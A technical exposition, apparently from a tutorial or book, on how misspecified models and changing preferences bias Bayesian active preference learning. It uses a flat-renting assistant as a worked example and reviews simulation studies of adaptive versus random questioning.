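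The methods also differ in how easy they are to inspect. Anyone can read a fixed list before the interview and see that it has no questions about noise. With random questions, an auditor can count how often each feature distinguishes the options in the pool. An auditor has to run an adaptive learner on many simulated tenants, or at least calculate the scores, to find out which subjects it will ever raise. But an adaptive learner can respond to the person. With a richer pool, it will ask fewer questions about rent if a tenant makes clear early on that rent isn't a concern, while a fixed list stays the same.

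If the hypotheses are right, asking about only a few topics does little harm to the record of tenants' preferences. Learner A loses nothing by never mentioning gardens if its tenants don't care about them. The choice of questions may still affect what tenants believe, though. Someone who answers nine questions about price and commute might reasonably conclude that the assistant can't search for anything else and not bother to mention a garden.

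### When the questions change the person

The proof assumes that the tenant's preferences exist before the interview and that no question changes them. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, point out that active learning usually relies on this assumption, and argue from research in moral psychology that it may fail for moral judgements. In one of their examples, study participants decide which of two patients should receive a kidney, given details such as each patient's working hours, years on the waiting list and number of elderly dependents. Someone who has never thought about such a choice may give inconsistent answers at first and settle on a view only after several cases. Before then, they may simplify their reasoning, consider more factors or change their mind completely.

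If that happens, the average can depend on the question. Suppose half of all tenants care only about price, as learner A's prior assumes. Question 1 makes some of them picture the long journey to work for the first time, and one price tenant in five becomes a commute tenant before answering. The learner still forecasts a 50% chance that the tenant will pick the cheap flat, but the real chance is now 42%. The average probability of "price only" after the answer is 0.42 × 0.9 + 0.58 × 0.1 = 0.436 instead of 0.5. If the learner had asked question 3 instead, and that question did not change any tenant's preferences, the average would have stayed at 0.5.

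Asking more questions wouldn't reveal the change. If these tenants keep their new preference, repeating question 1 will make learner A more and more certain that they care only about the commute. That will be true by then, but the question will have influenced it. Whether that is a problem depends on how the questions changed the tenant's mind. A tenant who hadn't considered the commute may be grateful for the reminder, while one who heard about nothing else may have come to overrate it, and the posterior would be the same for both.

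Shifting estimates also don't prove that the person has changed. In Hauser and Toubia's simulations, the bias grew over roughly the first 20 questions even though the simulated people's preferences stayed the same. Hauser and Toubia warn that this could be mistaken for a real change. A better test is to give similar groups of people different interviews and then ask everyone the same final questions. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4's interviews this way and found no large shift in one direction. The risk of changing people's preferences is probably greater when the system also tells them what to concentrate on, as the robot in the coffee study did.

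Danaf and colleagues also assume stable preferences, but they say their analysis can cover changing ones if the model explicitly describes how they change. For the flat assistant, this would mean adding hypotheses such as "cares only about price until asked about the commute". The designer would then need to know in advance how each question affects people's preferences, which is harder to find out than the preferences themselves.

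## What happens when the person's preferences fit none of the hypotheses

When a person's preferences match none of the learner's hypotheses, the learner will still describe them with one hypothesis or a mixture, because Bayes' rule can't add new ones. Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that no hypothesis, combined with the response model, gives the correct probabilities for the person's answers. With enough answers, the posterior usually settles on the hypothesis whose predictions come closest. Which hypothesis is closest can depend on the questions asked, so the learner's choice of questions can permanently bias its conclusion about the person.

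### Measuring which hypothesis comes closest

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If $p(a \mid Q)$ is the real chance that the person gives answer $a$ to question $Q$, the divergence of hypothesis $h$ on that question is

$$D(Q, h) = \sum_a p(a \mid Q)\,\log_2\frac{p(a \mid Q)}{P(a \mid Q, h)}$$

The divergence is zero if $h$ predicts the correct probabilities and positive otherwise. Suppose a tenant picks the cheap flat half the time, while "price only" predicts 90%. The divergence is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1) = 0.74 bits. If the tenant picks it 90% of the time and a hypothesis predicts 10%, the divergence is 2.54 bits.

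This measure matters because of how Bayes' rule adds up evidence. After $n$ answers, the odds between two hypotheses are

$$\log_2\frac{P(h \mid \text{answers})}{P(h' \mid \text{answers})} = \log_2\frac{P(h)}{P(h')} + \sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{P(a_t \mid Q_t, h)}{P(a_t \mid Q_t, h')}$$

For a given question, each term in the sum has an average value of $D(Q, h') - D(Q, h)$ over the person's real answers. The hypothesis with the smaller average divergence therefore gains on the other at a steady rate. An average difference of 0.1 bits per question turns even odds into about 1,000 to one after 100 questions, even if both hypotheses describe the person badly.

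High odds favour one hypothesis only relative to another. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* illustrates this with a test of whether a success rate equals some fixed value or lies below it. If all $n$ attempts succeed, the evidence favours the fixed value by a factor of $n + 1$. Twenty successes in a row therefore favour a success rate of exactly 10% over a lower one by 21 to one, although the probability of such a run at a 10% rate is only 10⁻²⁰.

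Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior becomes confined to a set of hypotheses that depends on the model, on which hypotheses the prior allows, and on how the observations really arise. If the set contains more than one hypothesis, the posterior may never converge. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the theory to very large hypothesis spaces, such as all possible shapes of a curve. They proved that the posterior concentrates near the hypothesis with the smallest divergence if the prior puts enough probability close to that hypothesis and the hypothesis space isn't too complex.

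Their theorems assume that the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution. Questions drawn at random from a fixed mix satisfy this, because each question and its answer together count as one observation. With a fixed list of different questions, the answers can have different distributions even if they are independent. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) offers a preliminary extension to this case. If the learner uses earlier answers to choose the next question, the observations are no longer independent either. For a short list of hypotheses like Learner A's, the argument from the odds still works as long as no hypothesis gives a possible answer zero chance, because the random deviations then average out however the learner chooses its questions.

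### The best fit depends on the questions

The divergence that decides the outcome is an average over the questions asked. If a share $q(Q)$ of the interview goes to question $Q$, it is

$$\bar D(h) = \sum_Q q(Q)\,D(Q, h)$$

The best-fitting hypothesis is the one that makes this average smallest. If the true hypothesis is on the list, it has a divergence of zero on every question, so no mix of questions can make another hypothesis fit better. At worst, a rival fits equally well on the questions asked. Under misspecification, one hypothesis may fit better on some questions and another on the rest, so which fits better overall depends on the shares $q(Q)$.

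Sloman and colleagues illustrate this with an example where the true answer is $x^2$ plus noise. They compare a model that fits a multiple of $x^2$ with a misspecified one that fits a multiple of $x$, training each on points from the whole range and then on points from only part of it. Training on the restricted range doesn't harm the first model's predictions elsewhere, but it makes the second model's much worse. For example, if $x$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best straight line through the origin has a slope of 0.75. If the learner sees only the lower half of the range, the best slope is 0.375, and more data from that half will make the learner more certain of that slope.

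The designer has to specify the target distribution of later situations to determine which model fits best. Sloman and colleagues define the best-fitting model by its average error on this distribution. Citing Sugiyama (2005) and Bach (2006), they note that active learning on a misspecified model can produce active learning bias. This is extra error that remains no matter how many answers the learner collects, because the questions don't represent the target distribution.

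### A tenant who cares only about gardens

Learner A always asks question 1, which has the tenant choose between a cheap flat and a near one. A tenant who cares only about gardens answers at random. The learner's hypotheses, "price only" and "commute only", both have a divergence of 0.74 bits from these answers, so on average the answers don't support one over the other.

The learner still usually becomes confident in a false hypothesis. Each choice of the cheap flat multiplies the odds in favour of "price only" by nine, and each choice of the near flat divides them by nine, so the odds return to even only if the tenant has chosen each flat equally often. After ten answers, the chance of a 5-5 split is 252/1,024, or about 25%. In the other 75% of interviews, one flat leads by at least two choices, so the odds are at least 81 to one and the learner is at least 98.8% sure of one of the two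 false hypotheses.

| Number of answers | Chance of being at least 98.8% sure | Chance of being more than 99.9% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 10 | 75% | 34% |
| 100 | 92% | 76% |

More answers therefore make unfounded certainty more likely. If the interview never ended, the learner would keep switching between being nearly certain about price and nearly certain about the commute. Berk had already shown by example that a posterior may never converge when several hypotheses remain in the final set.

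Kleijn and van der Vaart describe a similar tie, in which the true average is 0 but the model allows only averages of at least 1 or at most −1. They consider such ties somewhat artificial, but such ties may be more common in preference elicitation, because information gain favours questions on which the leading hypotheses predict opposite answers. Someone who cares about neither side of such a question will tend to answer at random.

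The garden question (question 3) still has zero expected information gain at every step, so the learner never has a reason to ask the only question this tenant would answer consistently.

Choosing among the three questions at random would produce a stable but wrong conclusion. Question 2 offers a cheap flat against an expensive one with a garden, and this tenant picks the garden 90% of the time. Under "price only", that choice has a 10% chance. Under "commute only", it has a 50% chance, because the two commutes are equal. After 30 random questions, the odds typically favour "commute only" by about a million to one. The tenant has said nothing about commuting, and the assistant reaches this conclusion only because "commute only" makes a weaker prediction about question 2 than "price only" does.

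### A tenant whose answers depend on a hidden feature

Suppose a tenant gives price a weight of 1, gardens a weight of 2 and the commute a weight of 0. When one flat is better than the other by one unit of reward, the tenant picks it 90% of the time. In question 1, the cheap flat is better by one unit, so the tenant picks it 90% of the time, just as "price only" predicts.

In a second version of question 1, the expensive, nearby flat has a garden. The garden adds two units, so that flat is now better by one, and the tenant picks the cheap one only 10% of the time, the same rate that "commute only" predicts. But Learner A doesn't record gardens, so it treats the two versions as identical and initially scores both at 0.531 bits.

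| Share of questions with the garden | Average divergence of "price only" (bits) | Average divergence of "commute only" (bits) | Where belief goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.54 | Price |
| 25% | 0.63 | 1.90 | Price |
| 50% | 1.27 | 1.27 | Undecided on average |
| 75% | 1.90 | 0.63 | Commute |
| 100% | 2.54 | 0 | Commute |

The version that makes up more than half of the questions decides the outcome, even if the majority is small. If 60 questions out of 100 have no garden, the tenant will pick the cheap flat about 58 times and the near one 42 times. That lead of 16 gives odds of more than a quadrillion to one for "price only". If the proportions are reversed, the odds are just as high for "commute only", although the tenant's tastes haven't changed.

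If every question includes the garden, the "commute only" hypothesis predicts the tenant's answers perfectly. The assistant may then recommend an expensive flat near work without a garden, which is the worst combination for this tenant.

Since the scores are equal, the mix of questions depends on something the designer may never have thought about. If the program breaks ties by taking the first question on the list, the order of the list determines what it concludes about the tenant. Small differences between flats can have the same effect. Suppose flats with gardens cost slightly more, and because of the larger price gap, the response model predicts a 91% chance that the tenant chooses the cheap flat under "price only". The garden version then starts with a score of 0.547 bits instead of 0.531 and stays ahead whatever the tenant answers, so the assistant asks it every time.

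A learner that drew its pairs at random would use the two versions in their market proportions. If a quarter of the expensive, nearby flats have gardens, it would settle on "price only", which correctly predicts this tenant's more likely choice in three out of four such pairs. Learner A, which asks only the garden version, would settle on "commute only", which is correct in one out of four. This difference is active learning bias, and its size in practice depends on how strongly the score favours unrepresentative questions and how badly the model fits, which Sloman and colleagues measured in simulations.

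### Questions that follow the leading hypothesis

With comparisons, unlike in the hidden garden example, the answers can also influence the mix of questions, so a hypothesis's early lead can reinforce itself.

Suppose the tenant cares equally about price and the commute. Learner A records both features, but its hypotheses allow only one of them to matter. To keep the questions simple, its designer has limited the pool to pairs of flats that differ in one feature. In the price question, the tenant chooses between a cheap flat and an expensive one with the same commute. In the commute question, the choice is between a near flat and a distant one at the same price. The tenant picks the cheap flat 90% of the time and the near flat 90% of the time.

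Both questions initially score 0.147 bits. If the assistant happens to begin with the price question and the tenant picks the cheap flat, the probability of "price only" rises to 64%. The price question now scores 0.141 bits and the commute question 0.130, so the assistant asks about price again. The tenant probably picks the cheap flat again, and each further answer adds an average of 0.53 bits of evidence for "price only". In at least 60% of interviews that begin this way, the assistant becomes increasingly certain that the tenant cares only about price. If it begins with the commute question, the same proportion end with "commute only".

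When "price only" leads, the score favours the price question because it is the better test of that hypothesis against "commute only". A tenant who ignored price would pick the expensive flat half the time. This tenant passes the test, but that doesn't show that price is all they care about. If the assistant had alternated between the two questions, the evidence for the two hypotheses would have balanced out on average. So choosing questions adaptively can produce a confident conclusion that a fixed list with equal numbers of each question wouldn't favour.

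### Which part of the model is wrong

*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2026) lists common causes of misspecification: omitted variables, mistaken beliefs about the structure of the errors, and a misinformed or overly limited range of models. For a preference learner, these correspond to a missing feature, a wrong response model and a wrong form of utility. A low prior on the true hypothesis can look similar at first, but it has a different remedy.

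**A low prior on the truth.** Suppose Learner A gives "garden only" a prior of 1% and splits the rest equally between its other two hypotheses. The tenant who cares only about gardens answers question 1 at random, as "garden only" predicts, so this hypothesis gains an average of 0.74 bits on each of the others per answer. Even if the learner asked only question 1, "garden only" would catch up with each of the others after about eight answers on average, or about 26 if its prior were one in a million. The number of answers needed grows only with the logarithm of the odds against "garden only", so more answers fix the problem unless its prior is exactly zero.

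A real interview may end before that happens. *Knowing what to know* also shows that a misinformed prior can bias the choice between models, in an example where two models predict different amounts of variation in the responses. The problem is temporary if the true hypothesis has some probability, but a tenant who answers only five questions will benefit little from that.

If the learner doesn't record whether an option has a garden, each of its hypotheses predicts the same answer with or without one, so neither more answers nor different priors will help. The data may also lack this feature, in which case the designer has to collect it before the learner can use it.

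**A wrong form of utility.** For the tenant who cared equally about price and the commute, the learner recorded both features but couldn't combine them. A learner that assumes additive utility has the same problem with a tenant who has a firm rent limit. The best fit to the tenant's answers then depends on which rents the learner asks about. If it asks mostly about rents far below the limit, it will conclude that rent matters little, and if it asks about rents on either side of the limit, it will conclude that rent matters a lot.

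The response model, which is the learner's assumption about how a tenant answers, can be wrong even when the tenant's preferences are on the list. Suppose a tenant who cares only about price is distracted and picks the cheap flat 60% of the time, instead of the 90% the learner assumes. "Price only" is still the best fit, so the learner will reach the right conclusion with enough answers, but it will be too confident along the way. After ten answers, there is a 17% chance that the tenant has picked the near flat more often, in which case the learner will be at least 98.8% sure of "commute only".

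Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, show that this false confidence needn't disappear with more data. Under misspecification, credible intervals, the ranges to which a posterior gives a stated probability, can be centred correctly on the best fit and still have the wrong width. In their example, a model estimates an average and assumes that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If it is really 3, a 95% interval contains the best-fitting value only 49% of the time. The interval and the typical error shrink at the same rate as data come in, so the percentage stays the same.

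Some errors in the response model do little damage. Kleijn and van der Vaart's 2006 paper shows that, under suitable conditions, a learner can assume bell-curve noise and still recover the right curve from ratings with noise of another shape. Errors that favour one answer are more harmful. Suppose a commute tenant takes the first flat shown 60% of the time without reading further and otherwise answers normally. The best-fitting hypothesis then depends on the order of the flats within each question. If the cheap flat always comes first, the tenant picks it 64% of the time and the learner settles on "price only". If the order is random, the tenant picks it 34% of the time and the learner correctly settles on "commute only".

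### Feedback that is wrong in a hidden subset of cases

A response model may also be right for most questions and wrong for a few. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) compares feedback that is unreliable only in some cases to a compass that points the wrong way in certain regions. Its theorem supports a much weaker conclusion than the one in the abstract, which is that any learning algorithm needs "exponentially many samples" to tell apart two reward functions that differ only in those cases, unless a calibration oracle identifies the cases.

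In the theorem, cases arrive at random and the learner decides whether to ask for feedback on each. A fraction $\alpha$ of them are problem cases. There, one answer has a chance of $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$ under one reward function and $\tfrac{1}{2} - \varepsilon$ under the other. Everywhere else, both functions predict the same feedback. If the two functions are equally likely beforehand, the chance of choosing the wrong one after $n$ cases is at least

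$$\frac{1}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\text{artanh}(2\varepsilon) \approx 8\varepsilon^2 \text{ for small } \varepsilon$$

This minimum error falls exponentially as the number of cases grows. To allow an error of at most $\delta$, the formula requires

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha\kappa}\,\ln\frac{1}{4\delta}$$

Halving $\alpha$ doubles this number, and halving a small $\varepsilon$ roughly quadruples it. If 5% of cases are problem cases and the feedback on them favours one answer 55 to 45, an error of at most 1% requires at least 3,200 random cases. That is far too many for one tenant, but the number doesn't grow exponentially as the problem cases become rarer or the bias weaker.

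The result for the oracle doesn't establish an advantage in the number of cases either. With the same numbers, the paper's guarantee for a learner with the oracle requires about 18,400 random cases, which is more than the minimum for a learner without one. The oracle could still spare the person effort, because the learner would need answers only for the 5% that are problem cases.

The assumptions also limit how far the bound applies to a learner that chooses its own questions. Such a learner can ask about problem cases instead of waiting for them to arrive. If both reward functions are among its hypotheses, every other question scores zero, so it will ask only about the problem cases, which reduces the minimum in the example from 3,200 to 160. The theorem also assumes that one of the two functions is true, so it covers a learner that has the right hypothesis but sees little relevant evidence.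 It gives no estimate for someone whose preferences are missing from the list, such as the tenant who cares only about gardens. Learner A can't identify that tenant's preferences from any number of answers.

### The same model chooses the questions and interprets the answers

A learner with fixed questions uses its model only to interpret the answers. Tang and colleagues point out that active learning also uses the model to select the data, so a mistake in the model affects both which data the learner collects and how it interprets them. Because Learner A has no hypothesis about gardens, it never asks the garden question and would ignore the answer if given one.

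Correcting only the choice of questions therefore isn't enough. Suppose an auditor forces the assistant to ask question 3 ten times, and the tenant picks the garden nine times. Under both hypotheses, the tenant was equally likely to pick either option each time, so the assistant's posterior doesn't change, even though the answers are evidence that the tenant prefers the garden.

Correcting the interpretation afterwards isn't always enough either. Suppose the tenant has answered question 1 ten times, choosing each flat five times, and the designer then adds the hypotheses "garden only", "parking only" and "quiet street only". If the two flats don't differ in any of these, each new hypothesis gives the tenant a 50% chance of choosing each flat. The answers then raise the probability of all three by the same factor relative to "price only" and "commute only", so they can't show which of the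 three is right.

The tenant's hidden taste for gardens is harder to recover. If every question included the garden, an interest in gardens and price explains the answers exactly as well as an interest in the commute. Kleijn and van der Vaart describe the general limitation, which is that the posterior can't distinguish hypotheses that differ only where no observation can fall. The designer would need new answers to the version without a garden. Even then, the old answers will be useful only if the assistant recorded which flats it showed, because its features don't indicate which had gardens.

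## What simulations show when the model of the person is wrong

Invented cases, such as the tenant with a hidden taste for gardens, show that a wrong model can make carefully chosen questions misleading, but not how large the extra error usually is. Researchers have studied this in simulations, where a program with known preferences answers the questions, so they can check exactly what the learner got wrong. Sloman and colleagues found that when the learner's model was wrong, adaptive questions, which the learner picks itself, led to worse predictions than random ones. Keswani and colleagues mostly found that adaptive questions lost their advantage without doing much harm.

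### Fitting a straight line to a curve

Sloman and colleagues express active learning bias as a proportion of the error that the learner can't avoid:

$$\text{ALB} = \frac{\text{average error with adaptive questions}}{\text{average error of the best-fitting hypothesis}} - 1$$

Both averages are over the target distribution. A value of 0.2 means the learner's error is 20% larger than that of the best hypothesis on its list. The error on each prediction is the logarithm of one over the probability the learner gave to the actual answer. That error is 0.15 bits if the probability was 90% and 3.3 bits if it was 10%, so confident mistakes produce large errors.

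In the first simulations, a learner estimates a curve. It picks a point between 0 and 100, observes the height of the curve there plus some noise, and repeats this 100 times. The true curve is quadratic, so it contains an $x^2$ term. One learner assumes a straight line, another a quadratic curve and another a cubic one. Only the straight line is misspecified, because a cubic with a zero coefficient on $x^3$ is a quadratic.

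Over 1,000 runs, the quadratic and cubic learners improved faster with adaptive questions than with random ones, and they reached the error of the best fit with either kind. The straight-line learner ended up with a larger error when the questions were adaptive than when they were random.

If a learner assumes the true curve is a straight line, the most informative points to ask about are the ends of the range. Suppose the curve is actually $x^2$ between 0 and 1. Leaving noise aside, a learner that asks only about the ends will fit the line $y = x$, which has an average squared error of 1/30. The best line for the whole range is $y = x - 1/6$, with an error of 1/180, so asking only about the ends makes the squared error six times as large.

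The bias also grew with the degree of misspecification, both here and when a quadratic learner faced a cubic curve. In linear regression, the questions don't depend on how wrong the model is, but the same unrepresentative questions did more damage when the model was further from the truth. Sloman and colleagues had expected the bias to grow, but because they thought a learner with a worse model would choose worse questions. The bias grew in the same way when the researchers themselves restricted the range of questions.

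A smaller set of simulations used yes-or-no answers, which are closer to comparisons. A learner that assumed a linear function inside the logistic curve again did worse with adaptive questions when the true function was quadratic.

### Choosing between gambles

The preference experiment uses 200 randomly generated gambles. In each question, the simulated person accepts or refuses a gamble that may win or lose money. The learner asks 100 questions, and the researchers then test its predictions on all 200 gambles. They repeat this 1,000 times for each comparison of adaptive and random questions.

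The learner assumes expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability. In the simplified version used here, a gamble with probability $p$ of winning $G$ and probability $1-p$ of losing $L$ is worth

$$V = p\,G^{\alpha} - (1-p)\,L^{\alpha}$$

The chance of accepting it is a logistic function of $V$. The learner has to estimate only $\alpha$, which determines how quickly extra money loses its value, and it considers 1,001 possible values between 0 and 1.

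When the simulated people followed this theory, the learner improved faster with adaptive questions than with random ones, and both methods brought its error close to that of the true model.

In the other runs, the simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and care more about losses than about equal gains. Psychologists consider it a better description of how people make such choices. The value of a gamble becomes

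$$V = w(p)\,G^{\alpha} - w(1-p)\,\Lambda\,L^{\alpha}, \qquad w(p) = e^{-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}}$$

$\Lambda$ is the extra weight on losses, and $\gamma$ controls how much people distort probabilities. The researchers drew $\Lambda$ at random between 1 and 2 and $\gamma$ at random between 0 and 1, so no value of $\alpha$ alone could reproduce the answers.

Two gambles show the conflict. Suppose a person has $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\Lambda = 1.5$.

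| Gamble | Person accepts | Expected utility, $\alpha = 0$ | Expected utility, $\alpha = 0.69$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €100, otherwise lose €50 | 43% | 50% | 99% |
| 10% chance of winning €100, otherwise lose €4 | 51% | 31% | 51% |

Because the first gamble's possible gain is larger than its equally likely loss, the learner can't predict that the person will usually refuse it. The highest chance of refusal it can predict is 50%, at $\alpha = 0$. If it asks mostly about gambles like the second, it will settle near $\alpha = 0.69$ and be almost certain that the person would accept the first. Its estimate of $\alpha$ therefore depends on which gambles it asks about.

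In the prospect theory simulations, adaptive questions consistently led to a larger error than random ones. Bias generally increased with misspecification, although the relationship was weaker than for the curves. The bias shrank when the learner assumed noisier answers.

A designer could easily make this kind of mistake, since expected utility is a standard assumption. But this version of the theory is deliberately simple, and a learner that can adjust only one number has few ways to compensate for an error elsewhere in its model. The experiment shows that the bias can occur in preference learning, though it might be smaller in a learner with more parameters to adjust.

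### Agents that a linear model can't describe

Keswani and colleagues simulated people comparing patients who need a kidney. Their linear learner assumes that each patient's priority is a weighted sum of features such as years on the waiting list. They varied the number of features from 3 to 15 and the number of comparisons from 5 to 50. After each interview, they measured how often the learner correctly predicted the person's choices in 1,000 new comparisons, and they averaged the results over 50 simulated people in each setting.

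The simulations compared random questions with two adaptive methods. The Bayesian method uses the information-gain score from Houlsby and colleagues. The version-space method fits a linear rule to the answers so far and asks about the comparison closest to the point where that rule would switch from one patient to the other. Both methods choose each question from 1,000 newly drawn comparisons.

When people used a weighted sum, answered without noise and kept the same preferences, both adaptive methods beat random questions in every setting. The researchers then violated the linear assumption in different ways.

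| How the simulated person decides | Adaptive questions compared with random ones |
|---|---|
| If-then rules in a shallow tree, few features | Similar or worse |
| If-then rules in a shallow tree, many features | Bayesian method marginally better after 30 questions |
| Weighted sum with a few interactions between features | Both methods can be better after 30 questions |
| Weighted sum with many interactions | Little or no advantage, and all methods less accurate |
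| Weighted sum that includes features the learner lacks | Smaller advantage the more features are missing |

The tenant with a firm rent limit resembles the people who use if-then rules. For the tenant who wants parking only when the flat is far from work, the features interact. Learner A lacks the feature that the garden tenant cares about.

The advantage probably shrinks because adaptive methods tend to choose close comparisons, where anything missing from the model matters most. Suppose the features missing from the model shift the difference between two options by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1. If the features in the model favour one option by 2 units, the person will choose that option 98% of the time. If they favour it by only 0.2 units, the figure drops to 58%, and the answer provides little information about the weights the learner is trying to estimate.

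The simulations with noisy answers support the same conclusion. When Keswani and colleagues added noise after the person had valued the two patients, the Bayesian method kept its advantage even with a lot of noise, while the version-space method lost it. The information-gain score can avoid comparisons that are too close, but the version-space method has no such correction.

But when the noise was in the weights, so that the person valued the features slightly differently each time, neither adaptive method did better than random questions in most settings. The advantage of adaptive questions therefore depends on the source of the noise as well as its size.

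### Preferences that change during the interview

Even a learner with the right features and the right form of utility can fail if it assumes that preferences never change. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who changed their weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some switched to relying on a single feature, either their most important one or one picked at random. Others started with one feature and later used all of them, and the rest switched to entirely new weights.

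With five features and an early change, the Bayesian method recovered well. When the simulated people kept only their most important feature after question 10, it overtook random questioning within ten more questions. Even when they switched to new weights, it overtook random questioning within 20.

With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, the results were worse. For people who kept only their most important feature, both adaptive methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the interview. Both also had difficulty recovering from a complete switch. They had chosen their earlier questions to learn about preferences that no longer existed, and they kept using those answers to choose new questions. When people changed less, for example by going from all the features to the four most important, both methods recovered well.

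To justify these scenarios, Keswani and colleagues cite data on real people. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues ran two studies, one with 30 participants and one with 82. They asked participants to choose between pairs of fictional kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared in every session.

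People departed from their own usual answer an average of 10–18% of the time on repeated comparisons that were controversial, meaning that participants disagreed with each other. On the uncontroversial ones in the larger study, they did so at most 1% of the time. The 90% reliability in the flat examples is therefore realistic for difficult choices but far too low for obvious ones. The rate also varied between individuals, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points on the controversial comparisons.

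It isn't clear from these figures whether people were inattentive, found the patients nearly equal or had changed their minds. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence in a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, which analysed 404 people who had completed three to five sessions. Answers to repeated comparisons changed 6–20% of the time, more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were.

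Random errors alone wouldn't make models from distant sessions differ more than models from neighbouring ones, so at least some people seem to have changed how they decided. Some used fewer features over time, much like the simulated people who simplified their preferences, while others varied with no clear direction. Prediction error rates were 5–16% higher for participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for stable participants.

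### Three ways of choosing questions for an assistive robot

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, simulated a robot that physically assists its user, such as an exoskeleton that helps someone walk. The user cares about outcomes such as how tiring walking is, but the robot can't measure these until the user has tried a setting. It therefore has to learn both what each setting does to the user and which outcomes the user prefers. The robot asks the user to compare each new setting with the previous one.

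The simulations compared three ways of choosing the next setting. One picks at random. Another picks the setting that maximises the mutual information between the user's answer and their preferences, assuming the outcome the robot expects. The paper's own method, Boundary Lookahead, identifies 32 settings that the robot expects to teach it most about the user's preferences and whose effects it could predict better after more trials. It then chooses the trial expected to reduce uncertainty about the whole group the most.

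The main comparison used 30 simulated users and eight outcomes. Park and Collins counted how many questions the robot needed before its error rate in predicting preferences on new pairs fell to 10%. The times below use their assumption of two minutes per question.

| Method | Questions needed | Time for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | 32 hours |
| Mutual information | 563 | 19 hours |
| Boundary Lookahead | 413 | 14 hours |

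The numbers are this high partly because the test included many pairs that the user valued almost equally. On pairs with a clearer difference, Boundary Lookahead needed only about 50 questions.

These figures come from simulations in which the users' true preferences and the robot's model of them were both smooth, nonlinear functions from the same family of Gaussian processes. The comparison therefore shows how much a good selection rule can save when the model is roughly right, but doesn't test what happens when the model is wrong.

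Even with a suitable model, choosing questions by mutual information did worse than choosing them at random on the easiest test pairs, and it took more questions when there were the most outcomes to consider. Park and Collins think the method tended to choose questions about parts of the outcome space where the robot had little data and its hypotheses disagreed only because they extrapolated differently. Bickford Smith and colleagues found a similar tendency to choose unusual cases in classification. When scoring questions, the mutual-information method also ignored the robot's uncertainty about what a setting would do, which may have contributed to the poor results.

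Park and Collins then replaced the flexible reward model with a linear one. The linear model's error levelled off above 10%, while the flexible model kept improving, which shows that better questions can't make up for a model that is too simple. They report this test only for Boundary Lookahead, so it doesn't show whether random questions would have led to a smaller error.

A milder mismatch did little harm, because a flexible curve can approximate many shapes. When the flexible model was tested on simulated users whose preferences came from three other families of functions, including neural networks, its error after 1,000 questions was 6.4–7.7%, compared with 6.9% for users from the matching family. Leaving out outcomes that users cared about increased the error sharply, because the model can't account for something the robot doesn't measure. Adding irrelevant outcomes increased it only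 modestly.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The number of answers the learner gets for each quantity it has to estimate probably explains much of the difference. In the gamble experiment, the learner has 100 answers to estimate a single number. Random questions also provide enough information for that, so adaptive questions lose most of their speed advantage but are still biased. Keswani and colleagues' learner estimates up to 15 weights from at most 50 answers, or about three answers per weight. It is still short of information, so the efficiency of adaptive questions can make up for some bias.

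In both studies, a larger mismatch makes adaptive questions less attractive. Keswani and colleagues begin with a case in which adaptive questions are ahead, and the mismatch reduces that lead. Sloman and colleagues look at a stage where both methods would do equally well with the right model, so the mismatch puts adaptive questions behind. Keswani and colleagues stopped at 50 questions and might have found a clearer disadvantage in longer interviews.

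The studies also measure error differently. Keswani and colleagues count correct predictions, which ignores how confident the learner was. Suppose a tenant takes the cheaper flat 60% of the time. A learner that predicts this choice with 60% confidence and one that predicts it with 99% confidence will both be right 60% of the time. By Sloman and colleagues' measure, the first has an average error of 0.97 bits and the second has 2.67 bits. Misspecification typically produces unfounded certainty, so counting correct predictions misses part of the error it causes.

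Sloman and colleagues use the same model to choose the questions and interpret the answers, whereas Keswani and colleagues use the Bayesian model only to choose questions, then fit a separate linear classifier to the answers. The classifier is linear like the Bayesian model, so it doesn't remove the mismatch, but the learner's final predictions don't rely on the posterior that selected the questions.

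The effect of a missing feature also depends on whether it is correlated with the other features. If it varies independently of them, as it would in a simulation that draws each feature separately at random, it acts mostly like extra noise. In the earlier example, the hidden garden always came with the expensive, nearby flat, so it pushed the answers in one direction. A simulation with independent features would rarely produce this pattern, but a real housing market easily could.

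Tang and colleagues separate some of these influences mathematically by dividing the error on new cases into misspecification bias, estimation bias and a term for how much the chosen data amplify or dampen errors. Their upper bound on the total error depends on how wrong the model is, how representative the data are and how much the data dampen errors. Two learners with equally wrong models can therefore differ greatly in how well they predict new cases.

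### What simulated people leave out

In all these studies, the researchers decided how the simulated people would differ from the learner's model. The results therefore show what happens if people use if-then rules or distort probabilities to a certain degree, but not how many people do so. Sloman and colleagues based their simulated people on an established theory of human choice, but drew its parameters from ranges they had set themselves instead of estimating them from real choices.

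The simulated people also can't be influenced by the interview unless the researchers program them to be. Keswani and colleagues' agents change their preferences after a set number of questions, regardless of what those questions were about. The simulations therefore can't show whether ten questions about waiting lists would make someone care more about waiting lists, or whether adaptive questions are more likely than random ones to have this effect.

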